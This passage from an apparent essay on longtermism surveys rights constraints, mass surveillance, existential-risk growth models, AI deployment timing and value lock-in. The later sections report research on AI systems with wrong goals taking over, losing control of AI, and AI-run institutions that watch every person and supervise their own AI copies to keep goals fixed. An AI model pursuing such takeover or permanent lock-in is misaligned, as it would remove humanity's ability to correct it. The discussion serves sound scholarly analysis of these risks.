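Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate the most important decisions people face today. They wanted an argument that people who believe in rights could accept. Its main premise is that one ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint applies, and any personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They argue that the most important decisions today meet these conditions.

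Greaves and MacAskill support the premise with familiar cases. Kant held that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was wrong because so much is at stake. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. Greaves and MacAskill are mainly concerned with decisions about which charities to support and which career to choose, and someone who funds pandemic research instead of bed nets violates nobody's rights.

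The argument therefore does not license rights violations. A footnote gives two reasons why it would not justify atrocities such as the executions of the French Revolution. First, serious constraints are more plausibly absolute, or nearly so. Second, there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

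The second reason is weaker than it looks. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives and the peaceful alternative achieves all but a hundred-millionth of the long-term good, the difference is still worth a hundred million lives, enough to override a constraint with a million-life threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on the first reason. A forum post, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, calls the main premise extremely modest, because moderate believers in rights already allow high stakes to override even the most serious constraints. Many do, but that makes it harder to explain why the argument should apply only to charities and careers.

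A passage in *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, another forum discussion, suggests that the taboo on committing atrocities "for a brighter tomorrow" arose because such plans had not worked as promised. People who feel sure that a terrible act will save the world have usually been wrong. Even a consequentialist can therefore support a very strong rule against such acts on practical grounds, though this reason does not apply in a thought experiment that guarantees success.

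### Ways to protect a constraint

The simplest way to avoid swamping is to ignore very small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas identified a serious difficulty in 2020. Their argument uses a long series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of winning than the last but a far larger prize. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the safe option at the start to the risky one at the end must at some step turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small fall in its probability. If chances below one in a million are ignored, for instance, a chance just above that cutoff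 could justify enormous sacrifices, while one just below it would count for nothing.

Another problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is that it rules out the murder for $10,000 but not the Panopticon. A government considering the Panopticon would expect it to reduce the risk by whole percentage points, which is not negligible.

Another response is to give less weight to people who may never exist. The table shows how much an action would then have to reduce extinction risk to override a constraint with a threshold of a million lives.

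| Whose lives count | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ future people, in full | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10¹⁶ future people, at a thousandth of full weight | 1 in 10 million |
| Only the 8.3 billion people now alive | About 1 in 8,300 |

Even if future people count for nothing, reducing extinction risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point could override the constraint. Discounting future people modestly makes little difference, because there could be so many of them.

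The philosopher Giacomo Floris defends such a discount, without putting a number on it, in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (2026). Floris argues that people who will probably exist already have rights against us, so a generation that ignores climate change for trivial benefits wrongs them now. But their rights are less stringent than ours, because we value an expected person only for the sake of the actual person to come. So if the same money could either prevent equally serious climate harm in two thousand years or feed people who are hungry today, Floris thinks we should feed the hungry. Expected people's more important interests can still override our trivial ones. This seems sensible for climate policy, but preventing extinction raises the further question of whether an expected person has any claim to be born.

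In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen challenges the argument from high stakes on related grounds. Policies that change the far future also change who will be born, so the people who live in a bad future usually can't complain that another policy would have been better for them, because under that policy they would not have existed. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also undermine the duty to fight climate change, since climate policy changes who will be born too.

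In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran (2025) denies that enough small claims must eventually outweigh a large one. She imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or fund AI research that halves a one in a million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would raise each person's chance of survival by only five in ten million, while each patient faces almost certain death. She argues that claims based on such small risks are too weak to compete with the patients' claims, just as it would be wrong to let a child choke to avoid the tiny risk of crossing a road to help. Without the research, either nobody will die, which is almost certain, or all 100 million will, so the research can't be defended on the grounds that 50 people will die without it.

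In another paper, Curran concludes that contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, should consider many long-term interventions impermissible. Her view has a serious drawback, because it can apply to people already alive. If the research protected all 8.3 billion people now on Earth, it would save about 4,150 of them in expectation, but on her view the ten patients would still come first. Greaves and MacAskill object that such views would also excuse people from voting or from fighting in the Second World War, because one person's effect on any other was tiny in these cases. They concede that nobody in these examples gives up a chance to save many identified people. Karri Heikkinen argues that supporters of strong longtermism would do better to attack such views than to try to accommodate them.

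Still, comparing claims one at a time gives a plausible verdict on surveillance. Nobody could reasonably ask others to wear the cameras if they lowered each person's risk of death by one in ten billion, but people who wanted protection would have a strong claim to it if the reduction were ten percentage points. The constraint would still apply when the benefits were speculative, but might not when they were large and well supported.

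An absolute constraint holds no matter how many lives are at stake. An absolute right to privacy would therefore forbid the police from secretly reading one innocent person's letter, even to save everybody on Earth. An absolute prohibition on torture or on killing the innocent is more plausible, though many people would hesitate to uphold it if the alternative were certain extinction.

It is also unclear how an absolute constraint applies when nobody knows whether an act will break it. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006) that a simple probability cutoff causes problems. Suppose the police may detain a suspect who is at least 95% likely to be guilty, and they have two suspects, each with an independent 96% chance of guilt. They may detain either one, but the chance that both are guilty is only about 92%, so the cutoff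 seems to forbid detaining both. Police who detained thousands of suspects on such evidence would almost certainly detain some innocent people.

### Stopping an attacker and watching everyone

Most people who believe in side constraints allow force against someone who is about to release a plague, because the attacker has lost the right not to be stopped by threatening others. Watching everybody is different, because nearly all of the people watched threaten nobody and so have done nothing to lose their rights.

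But a measure can burden innocent people without seriously wronging them. Airports search every passenger, and few people think this violates an important right, perhaps because the search is brief and passengers can choose not to fly. Nozick's objection to sacrificing one person for others is also weaker when everyone shares the burden and everyone is safer. It still applies to people for whom exposure is especially harmful, such as dissidents.

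In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu shared Bostrom and Huemer's fear of what small groups could do with new technology, and argued that liberal democracies would need more surveillance to protect themselves. They doubted that privacy was a strong objection. People have an interest in keeping facts about themselves from others, but it is harder to show that they have a right to do so, since people constantly learn things about one another without wronging anyone. If privacy is only an interest, a government can weigh it directly against safety, without first showing that the danger is great enough to override a right.

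One reply is that surveillance can violate other rights. In "The Right to Privacy" (1975), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that privacy rights are really a collection of rights over one's body and property. Even if she was right, a state that forced people to wear cameras in their own homes would interfere with both kinds of rights.

Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, separates three worries: that the state collects people's data, that somebody looks at it, and that somebody misuses it. To test the first on its own, he imagines a perfectly benign democracy that collects everything, never allows improper access and never enforces unjust laws. He admits the idea makes him uneasy, but thinks we should welcome such a system because it would make people safer with no obvious drawback.

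He distinguishes losing control of information from having someone see it. If a stranger looks after a lost diary without opening it, the owner temporarily loses control of it, but nobody learns her secrets. In the Panopticon, everyone would permanently lose control of their information, but human officers would see only what the software flagged.

Some philosophers would object even to the benign version. On a republican view of freedom, people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. Königs can answer that his imaginary state has excellent checks. But he also warns that established democracies may decay, and then surveillance built for good purposes would serve bad ones. If the chance of such decay were 0.5% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 39% over one century and 78% over three, so a permanent system would probably outlive the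 government that people trusted to run it.

### Emergency powers and permanent danger

Governments already have legal tests for suspending rights in an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, allows this when a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee added that the measures must be exceptional and temporary. States may never suspend some rights, including freedom from torture and slavery. Privacy is not one of these, so the treaty in effect makes it a constraint with a threshold rather than an absolute one.

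A measure fails the test of necessity if a milder one would be enough. In the earlier example, licensing laboratories achieved eight of the ten percentage points of safety that universal monitoring offered. A court would have to decide whether the last two were necessary, and the word "necessary" doesn't specify how much risk a society must tolerate.

A measure is proportionate if it fits the danger and does not burden people too much for what it achieves. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The judges noted that the government left British suspects free even though some of them posed a similar threat. The Panopticon would treat everyone alike, so this objection would not apply to it. But it would burden billions of innocent people, and a government would have to show that targeted surveillance could not achieve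 nearly as much.

The requirement that emergency measures be temporary is the hardest to meet, because a black ball with no defence would be a permanent danger. Some emergencies have already lasted a long time. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and then moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. The European Court of Human Rights noted in 2009 that it had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, although the length of an emergency could affect whether the measures were proportionate.

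A government facing a permanent danger could stop calling it an emergency and defend its measures more honestly under ordinary law. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only with safeguards at every stage, and it found the British safeguards inadequate. Putting cameras in every home would be much harder to defend than bulk interception.

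Alternatively, a legislature could keep renewing temporary powers. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each renewal should need a larger majority, rising to 80%, so that a minority could end an emergency that had gone on too long. If a legislature had to renew the Panopticon every two months, with a 99% chance of success each time, the system would have about a 0.25% chance of lasting a century without a lapse.

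Time limits on emergency powers protect liberty, which makes them attractive to anyone worried about tyranny. But they are safe only if a society can survive for a while without those powers. Under the most extreme versions of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it cannot, because a single lapse could end humanity.

### What citizens would accept

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley add a democratic limit by arguing that governments should prevent catastrophes on terms their citizens would accept. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade.

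Shulman and Thornley describe a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new germs and work on AI safety, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, and with a steep discount of 7% a year because the benefit comes later, saving these lives is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive. The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic.

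A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would go much further. It could justify paying researchers to abandon slightly risky work, building sealed underground colonies, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would not keep a government that did this. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and additional ones overlap with them. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

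Someone who applies maxipok without restrictions would choose the stricter policy even if it were only slightly safer. Reducing existential risk by another hundredth of a percentage point would be worth 10¹² lives on Bostrom's conservative estimate. Shulman and Thornley reply that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that a public afraid of extreme demands may refuse to cooperate at all. They want longtermists to commit, both privately and publicly, to asking governments for no more than cost-benefit analysis supports, counting what citizens are willing to pay for purely altruistic reasons. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

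Bostrom had suggested that a majority of the world's population would probably favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. That is a weaker democratic test, because a government can easily imagine that people would agree with it if they thought harder.

The ordinary cost-benefit test could also reject the Panopticon. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, cutting the risk by a full percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion, or $20,000 for each American. A surveillance system that achieved this and cost nothing to run would still fail the test if Americans valued a decade of freedom from it at more than $20,000 each on average.

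But cost-benefit analysis gives little protection to minorities. Suppose the government could achieve the same reduction by monitoring only 330,000 people, one American in a thousand, and each of them valued not being monitored at $1 million. The total cost to them would be $330 billion, about a twentieth of the benefit. The programme would easily pass the test and might be very popular, even if nearly all the people monitored were innocent.

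## Models of growth, stagnation and risk, 2019 to 2026

A society that stopped developing technology would still face existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to alter viruses. Joy assumed that stopping the most dangerous research would make survival more likely. Several economists and philosophers have since built models in which a general halt to technological development makes catastrophe almost certain.

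### The arithmetic of standing still

The models start from the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is

(1 − h)^t.

However small the yearly hazard h is, humanity's chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the years pass. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate policy, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%.

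If humanity instead goes through one dangerous transition, with a 10% risk of catastrophe and no hazard afterwards, its chance of survival is 90% over any period. Standing still is then safer only for about the first 105 years. The last column of the table assumes that the transition leaves behind a hazard of 0.01% a year.

| Years | Standing still | Transition that ends the hazard | Transition that leaves some hazard |
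|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 105 | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 33% |

If some hazard remains after the transition, the transition starts to bring a net benefit after about 117 years instead of 105. But a constant hazard still destroys humanity eventually, so the transition secures a very long future only if the hazard keeps falling afterwards.

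These figures also depend on the assumption that stagnation is definitely dangerous. If there is a 50% chance that existing technology carries no existential risk, the long-run chance of surviving stagnation is at least 50%. To prefer stagnation to the transition for the sake of the very long run, someone would have to be more than 90% confident that the hazard of stagnation is practically zero.

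Stagnation might be safe at some levels of technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that rate, a society without dangerous technology would have about a 99.9% chance of surviving 1,000 years. But returning to earlier technology isn't a solution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world returned to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

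William MacAskill worried that stagnation could come without anyone choosing it, as birth rates fell and new ideas became harder to find. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argued that humanity might then get stuck at an unsustainable level of technology. If progress had ended in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels without good substitutes. If it ended when people could make engineered plagues but not reliably stop them, they would remain exposed until one caused a catastrophe. This is a strong argument against stopping at such a level forever. It doesn't show that the next level is safer, so someone who expects worse inventions could accept the argument and still want to delay those inventions.

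### How growth could buy safety

Aschenbrenner first modeled this problem alone, in a 2020 research paper, and later rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell. He summed up his view in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

In the simplest version of the joint model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and a growing society passes through every level once. A society that grows twice as fast spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the risk there. Faster growth therefore improves the chance of survival, unless the hazard never falls fast enough for survival to be possible, in which case catastrophe is certain at any growth rate.

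Nothing in this version explains why the hazard would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can trade consumption for safety. Let A be the most that people could consume with their technology, and x the fraction they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous production. The hazard rate is

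k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how well restraint works. In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but consuming only half of what is possible cuts it to a quarter. A society could therefore double its technology, keep its old standard of living and halve the hazard.

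Whether people would choose to do this depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose γ is 2, and measure consumption so that a level of 1 makes life barely worth living. Well-being at consumption C is then 1 − 1/C. Someone who consumes 4 units would lose a third of their well-being by halving their consumption, while someone who consumes 40 would lose less than 3%. Caution therefore takes much less well-being from the richer person, who also has more of it to lose if humanity goes extinct.

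This produces an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop. The hazard rises while a society is poor and accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As the society grows richer, it spends more and more on safety until the hazard falls. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year now, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049, and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on.

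A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap carried more than about a 1.1% risk of catastrophe, it would do more harm than good.

The safe future in this model is also heavily regulated. With the simulation's values, the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy eventually halves about every 58 years, although consumption keeps rising because technology grows faster than this fraction shrinks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument is no reason to leave dangerous technologies unregulated. However, their model counts lost consumption as the only downside of regulation. If part of the safety came from universal surveillance, the model would leave out the lost privacy and the risk of permanent tyranny.

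### What reverses the result

Survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard never falls fast enough to avoid catastrophe. When γ is below 1, faster growth can bring the catastrophe forward. β must also exceed α, because otherwise people cannot reduce the hazard without letting their consumption fall towards zero. Most estimates of γ are above 1, but nobody has measured α or β for existential risk.

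Even growth that never stops can be too slow. If technology grew in proportion to a fixed power of time, that power would have to be greater than five, given the simulation's values, for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. At exactly five, technology would still be growing at 1% a year after five centuries, but the hazard would fall too slowly.

A more serious difficulty arises if the danger comes from developing new technologies, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use ζ for how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time humanity spends at each level but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, these effects cancel. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Complete stagnation is then safest, because nobody takes any new risks.

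Good policy can soften this result. Once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, faster growth lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so people take more precautions, and some precautions cover many experiments at once. Officials who test wastewater for new germs can watch for leaks from ten laboratories about as easily as from one. But ten laboratories need ten sets of safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula probably understates the cost of reducing risks that arise together.

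All this assumes that governments respond sensibly. The same paper also describes a case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology, so speeding up technology enough turns a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, raise a related problem for AI. If AI systems with the wrong values take control before people are rich enough to want more safety, getting richer later will not help.

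Actual spending gives little reason to assume that policy will be sensible. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation. But the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones. It would justify spending more than 8% of GDP on the existential risk from AI, or nearly $10 trillion a year worldwide, even if future generations count for nothing.

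Leigh argued that the mix of innovation matters more than its speed, because companies profit from new capabilities while most of the benefit of safety research goes to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns a general acceleration, so it is compatible with Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high. Growth above that rate increases consumption but also increases risk.

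### Jones's choice between wealth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that can run an AI for as long as it likes. In his main example, each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. At the start, a year of life is worth as much as six years' consumption, so a 1% risk of losing each future year is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so the society should run the AI for another year. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should switch the AI off when that value reaches ten years' consumption.

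| γ | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | About 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

Two societies could agree about the dangers of AI and still make very different choices, only because one values extra wealth more. The risk worth taking can be much larger if AI also helps people live longer.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, growth leads to safety because humanity has to escape a danger that already exists. In Jones's model, people can end the danger by switching off the AI. The total risk depends on how much growth people get from the AI, not on how quickly they get it. If the AI raised consumption by 20% a year with a 2% yearly risk, running it for 20 years would bring the same wealth and the same 33% chance of extinction as 40 years at half the growth and half the yearly risk. Jones's model therefore fits a technology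 that people can still decline in an otherwise safe world.

Maxipok has odd implications in this model. If people could switch the AI off and keep the option of resuming later, Maxipok would require them to switch it off immediately, because consumption doesn't affect whether an outcome is OK. But if switching it off were irreversible and the AI were the only route to technological maturity, doing so would cause permanent stagnation. If maturity required running the AI for 100 years, Maxipok would then require accepting a 63% chance of extinction, because a 37% chance of an OK outcome is better than none. Someone with Jones's second set of preferences would switch it off after four and a half years.

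### Thorstad on cumulative risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects to the way longtermists describe such probabilities. He points out that when Bostrom valued a cut of a millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives, Bostrom must have meant a cut in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, so Bostrom's tiny reduction would require making every century roughly a hundred thousand times safer.

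People today can affect the risk in their own century, but probably not the risk a million years from now. If the risk is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is four if r is 20%. Eliminating all risk in the present century raises this to five. The gain would also be one century if r were 1%. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk makes reducing it less valuable, because the people saved from one danger will probably soon die from another.

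This changes what maxipok recommends without refuting it. If a high risk continues forever, no policy gives humanity an appreciable chance of surviving a billion years. Someone following maxipok should then focus nearly all their effort on scenarios in which the danger can end, even if those scenarios are very unlikely. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that the present danger is temporary, and thinks its supporters have not defended it well enough.

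According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he considered Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis. He objected that consumption drives the risk in the 2020 model, whereas in reality new technology probably creates the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model does not have this problem, and its hazard does rise directly with technology. But they still assume that rich societies can always buy enough safety, which may be false if Bostrom's urn contains a cheap weapon with no possible defence.

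### When to take the risk

A transition that is dangerous today may be safer in ten years. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed this improvement against the background hazard of waiting. If p is the current risk of the transition and r the proportion by which it falls each year, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when

r × p > h × (1 − p).

The left side is how much a year's progress reduces the risk, and the right side is the chance of losing an otherwise successful future during that year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition risk starts at 10%, the best waiting times are as follows.

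| Yearly fall in the transition risk | Best wait | Risk when the transition begins | Total chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 37 years | 4.7% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 22 years | 0.9% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 6 years | 0.1% | 99.2% |

The longest wait comes with fairly slow progress. If progress is slower still, waiting achieves too little, and if it is fast, the work is soon finished. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom found the same pattern for people already alive. For them, the main risk of waiting is ordinary death, at about 2.5% a year, instead of extinction, at 0.1% a year. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, his basic formula gives a wait of about nine years. With the same figures, minimizing existential risk would take a wait of about 38 years.

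Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research, and to slow again after the easier problems are solved. A few months of delay once the system exists could therefore be worth more than several years of delay beforehand. In his model of tests that a dangerous system tends to fail, developers do better to launch after good results and wait after bad ones than to fix a date in advance. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to Jones's model. The original calculation found no worthwhile pauses, but a correction in 2025 showed that some are worthwhile.

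The newest and most detailed of these models, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), separates the hazard of operating an AI system from the hazard of building a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of exposure to the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged, unless researchers use the time to make AI safer. Gan's example takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the risk of losing control of AI at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Limiting the risk to roughly 1% a month would require researchers to make the final system about 57 times safer. At the assumed productivity of safety research, this would take at least 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to it. The developer has at most 30 months before a rival might overtake it.

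Gan proposes doing safety research first and then repeating the original development schedule. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to that schedule, and can use the rest for safety. This reduces the risk from 75% to 8%, but customers lose about 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline, and nobody knows how productive it is.

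### Halts that maxipok can recommend

A temporary halt can be justified under Maxipok if people use the time to make a later transition safer. Suppose a ten-year halt cuts the risk of the transition from 10% to 5% while the background hazard remains 0.1% a year. The chance of an OK outcome rises from 90% to about 94% if the halt ends as planned. If the chance that it becomes permanent is more than about 4%, the halt lowers the overall chance of an OK outcome.

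Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anybody intending it. Whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors. Competition among several developers would probably prevent this, but a single world authority, though best able to enforce a pause, might be the least likely to end it because it could keep postponing the launch indefinitely.

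A selective halt has better prospects, because other research can continue. Suppose humanity is 50 years from a technology that will end the hazard, and one line of research causes four fifths of the 0.1% yearly risk until then. Abandoning that research cuts the total risk from about 5% to 1% if the technology still arrives on time. Abandoning the research is still worthwhile if it delays the technology by a century, but not if the delay is longer than about 200 years.

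The survival-only rule could recommend permanently halting all progress if people could first remove almost every man-made danger. Maxipok would not recommend this as long as some other course had any chance of an OK outcome, because permanent stagnation is not an OK outcome.

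## Locking in values early for the sake of safety, 2020 to 2025

A society could let technology advance while permanently fixing its values or form of government. People who fear catastrophe have reasons to want this early. If rival powers are racing to build a dangerous weapon, a permanent settlement between them ends the race. It can also shut out movements that might one day use the weapon. And if everyone knows what the law will be in a century, nobody has to strike first out of fear of what a rival's next government might do.

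In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that people who worry about a later fascist takeover might be tempted to lock in their own values, because leaving them open to change might seem "morally reckless". He added that fascists could reason the same way about liberal democracy. But anyone who locked in their values would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

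Maxipok can favour locking in values early. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100, and any future worth at least 50 counts as OK. Fixing today's values would guarantee a peaceful future worth 60. Leaving them open would give a 70% chance that people improve on them and reach a future worth 90, and a 30% chance that a tyrant takes over and the future is worth 10. Leaving them open has the higher expected value, 66 against 60, but maxipok favours fixing them because that makes an OK outcome certain.

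Moral uncertainty can reverse maxipok's recommendation, as it did for the regime that reduces future value by 30%. If there is a 35% chance that today's values contain a terrible error, locking them in gives only a 65% chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok recommends leaving them open. The counterexample also assumes that someone could lock them in.

### How AI could keep a goal fixed

Past rulers rarely locked anything in for long, because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or foreigners invaded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of the subject was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it.

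In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if it had AI that could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They did not argue that this was likely.

The institution first has to record its goals. A written constitution leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. But an AI system could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and the institution could then store the whole system. MacAskill compared this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the American Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

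Digital copies can be almost perfectly accurate. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong about one time in two billion. Keeping copies in many places also protects them from fires and earthquakes.

A mind cannot govern while it is in storage, however, and AI systems that run a government have to learn about a changing world. What they learn might alter their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested resetting these systems often and having less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, the institution could restart several copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions.

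The institution would also have to defend itself. If it began with overwhelming military and economic power, it would mainly need to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into space. In the extreme case, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimated that the computing power for each AI would cost about $10 an hour at 2022 prices. That is about $88,000 a year per person, and watching everyone on Earth would cost about six times today's world output. The price would have to fall about 600-fold to match the $140 a year that Bostrom allowed for his Panopticon, but they expected a large fall.

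All this requires AI systems that reliably pursue the founders' goals, and nobody yet knows how to build them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because it would not need superhuman AI and, without competitors, could use slow and expensive methods to check its systems. If nobody solves even this version, they expected AI systems with the wrong goals to take over, which would not leave the future open either.

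Several countries could use the same methods to enforce a treaty. They could jointly build an AI that embodied their compromise and give it control of the relevant weapons, so that none of them could cheat later. This could end an arms race, but it would also make any bad clause in the treaty very hard to remove.

### Changing beliefs, changing concepts and outside shocks

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that machines which never die would keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he pointed out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conceded part of this, saying that learning new facts might shift an AI's values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be.

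Concepts can also change. Suppose an institution exists to protect democracy, and then someone invents a digital person who can make a million copies of herself before an election. The original AI judge can rule on whether the copies may vote, but someone must first explain the new world to it, and the explanation may affect the ruling. Copying the judge perfectly does not help, because the difficulty is deciding what the old goal means.

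Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman replied that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any argument that would unsettle their values, or even stop progress in philosophy or technology altogether. But maxipok gives no reason to preserve values by halting technology for good, since permanent stagnation is not an OK outcome. If the institution let philosophy continue, all careful thinkers might eventually reach similar conclusions, which would limit the values it could preserve.

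Natural disasters are a smaller problem. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe each century. An AI-run institution as vulnerable to them as humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. It should do better, since machines do not catch diseases, and with nuclear power they could survive years without sunlight. A powerful alien civilization could overthrow it, but Hanson thought humanity's descendants would not meet one for roughly a billion years.

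An institution does not need all these defences at the start. It can use early security to gain more, as the dictator used ten secure years to win another twenty. Small chances of lock-in also add up over time. If each century carries a 5% chance that the world enters some permanent state, the chance that it has done so is 64% after 2,000 years and over 99% after 10,000.

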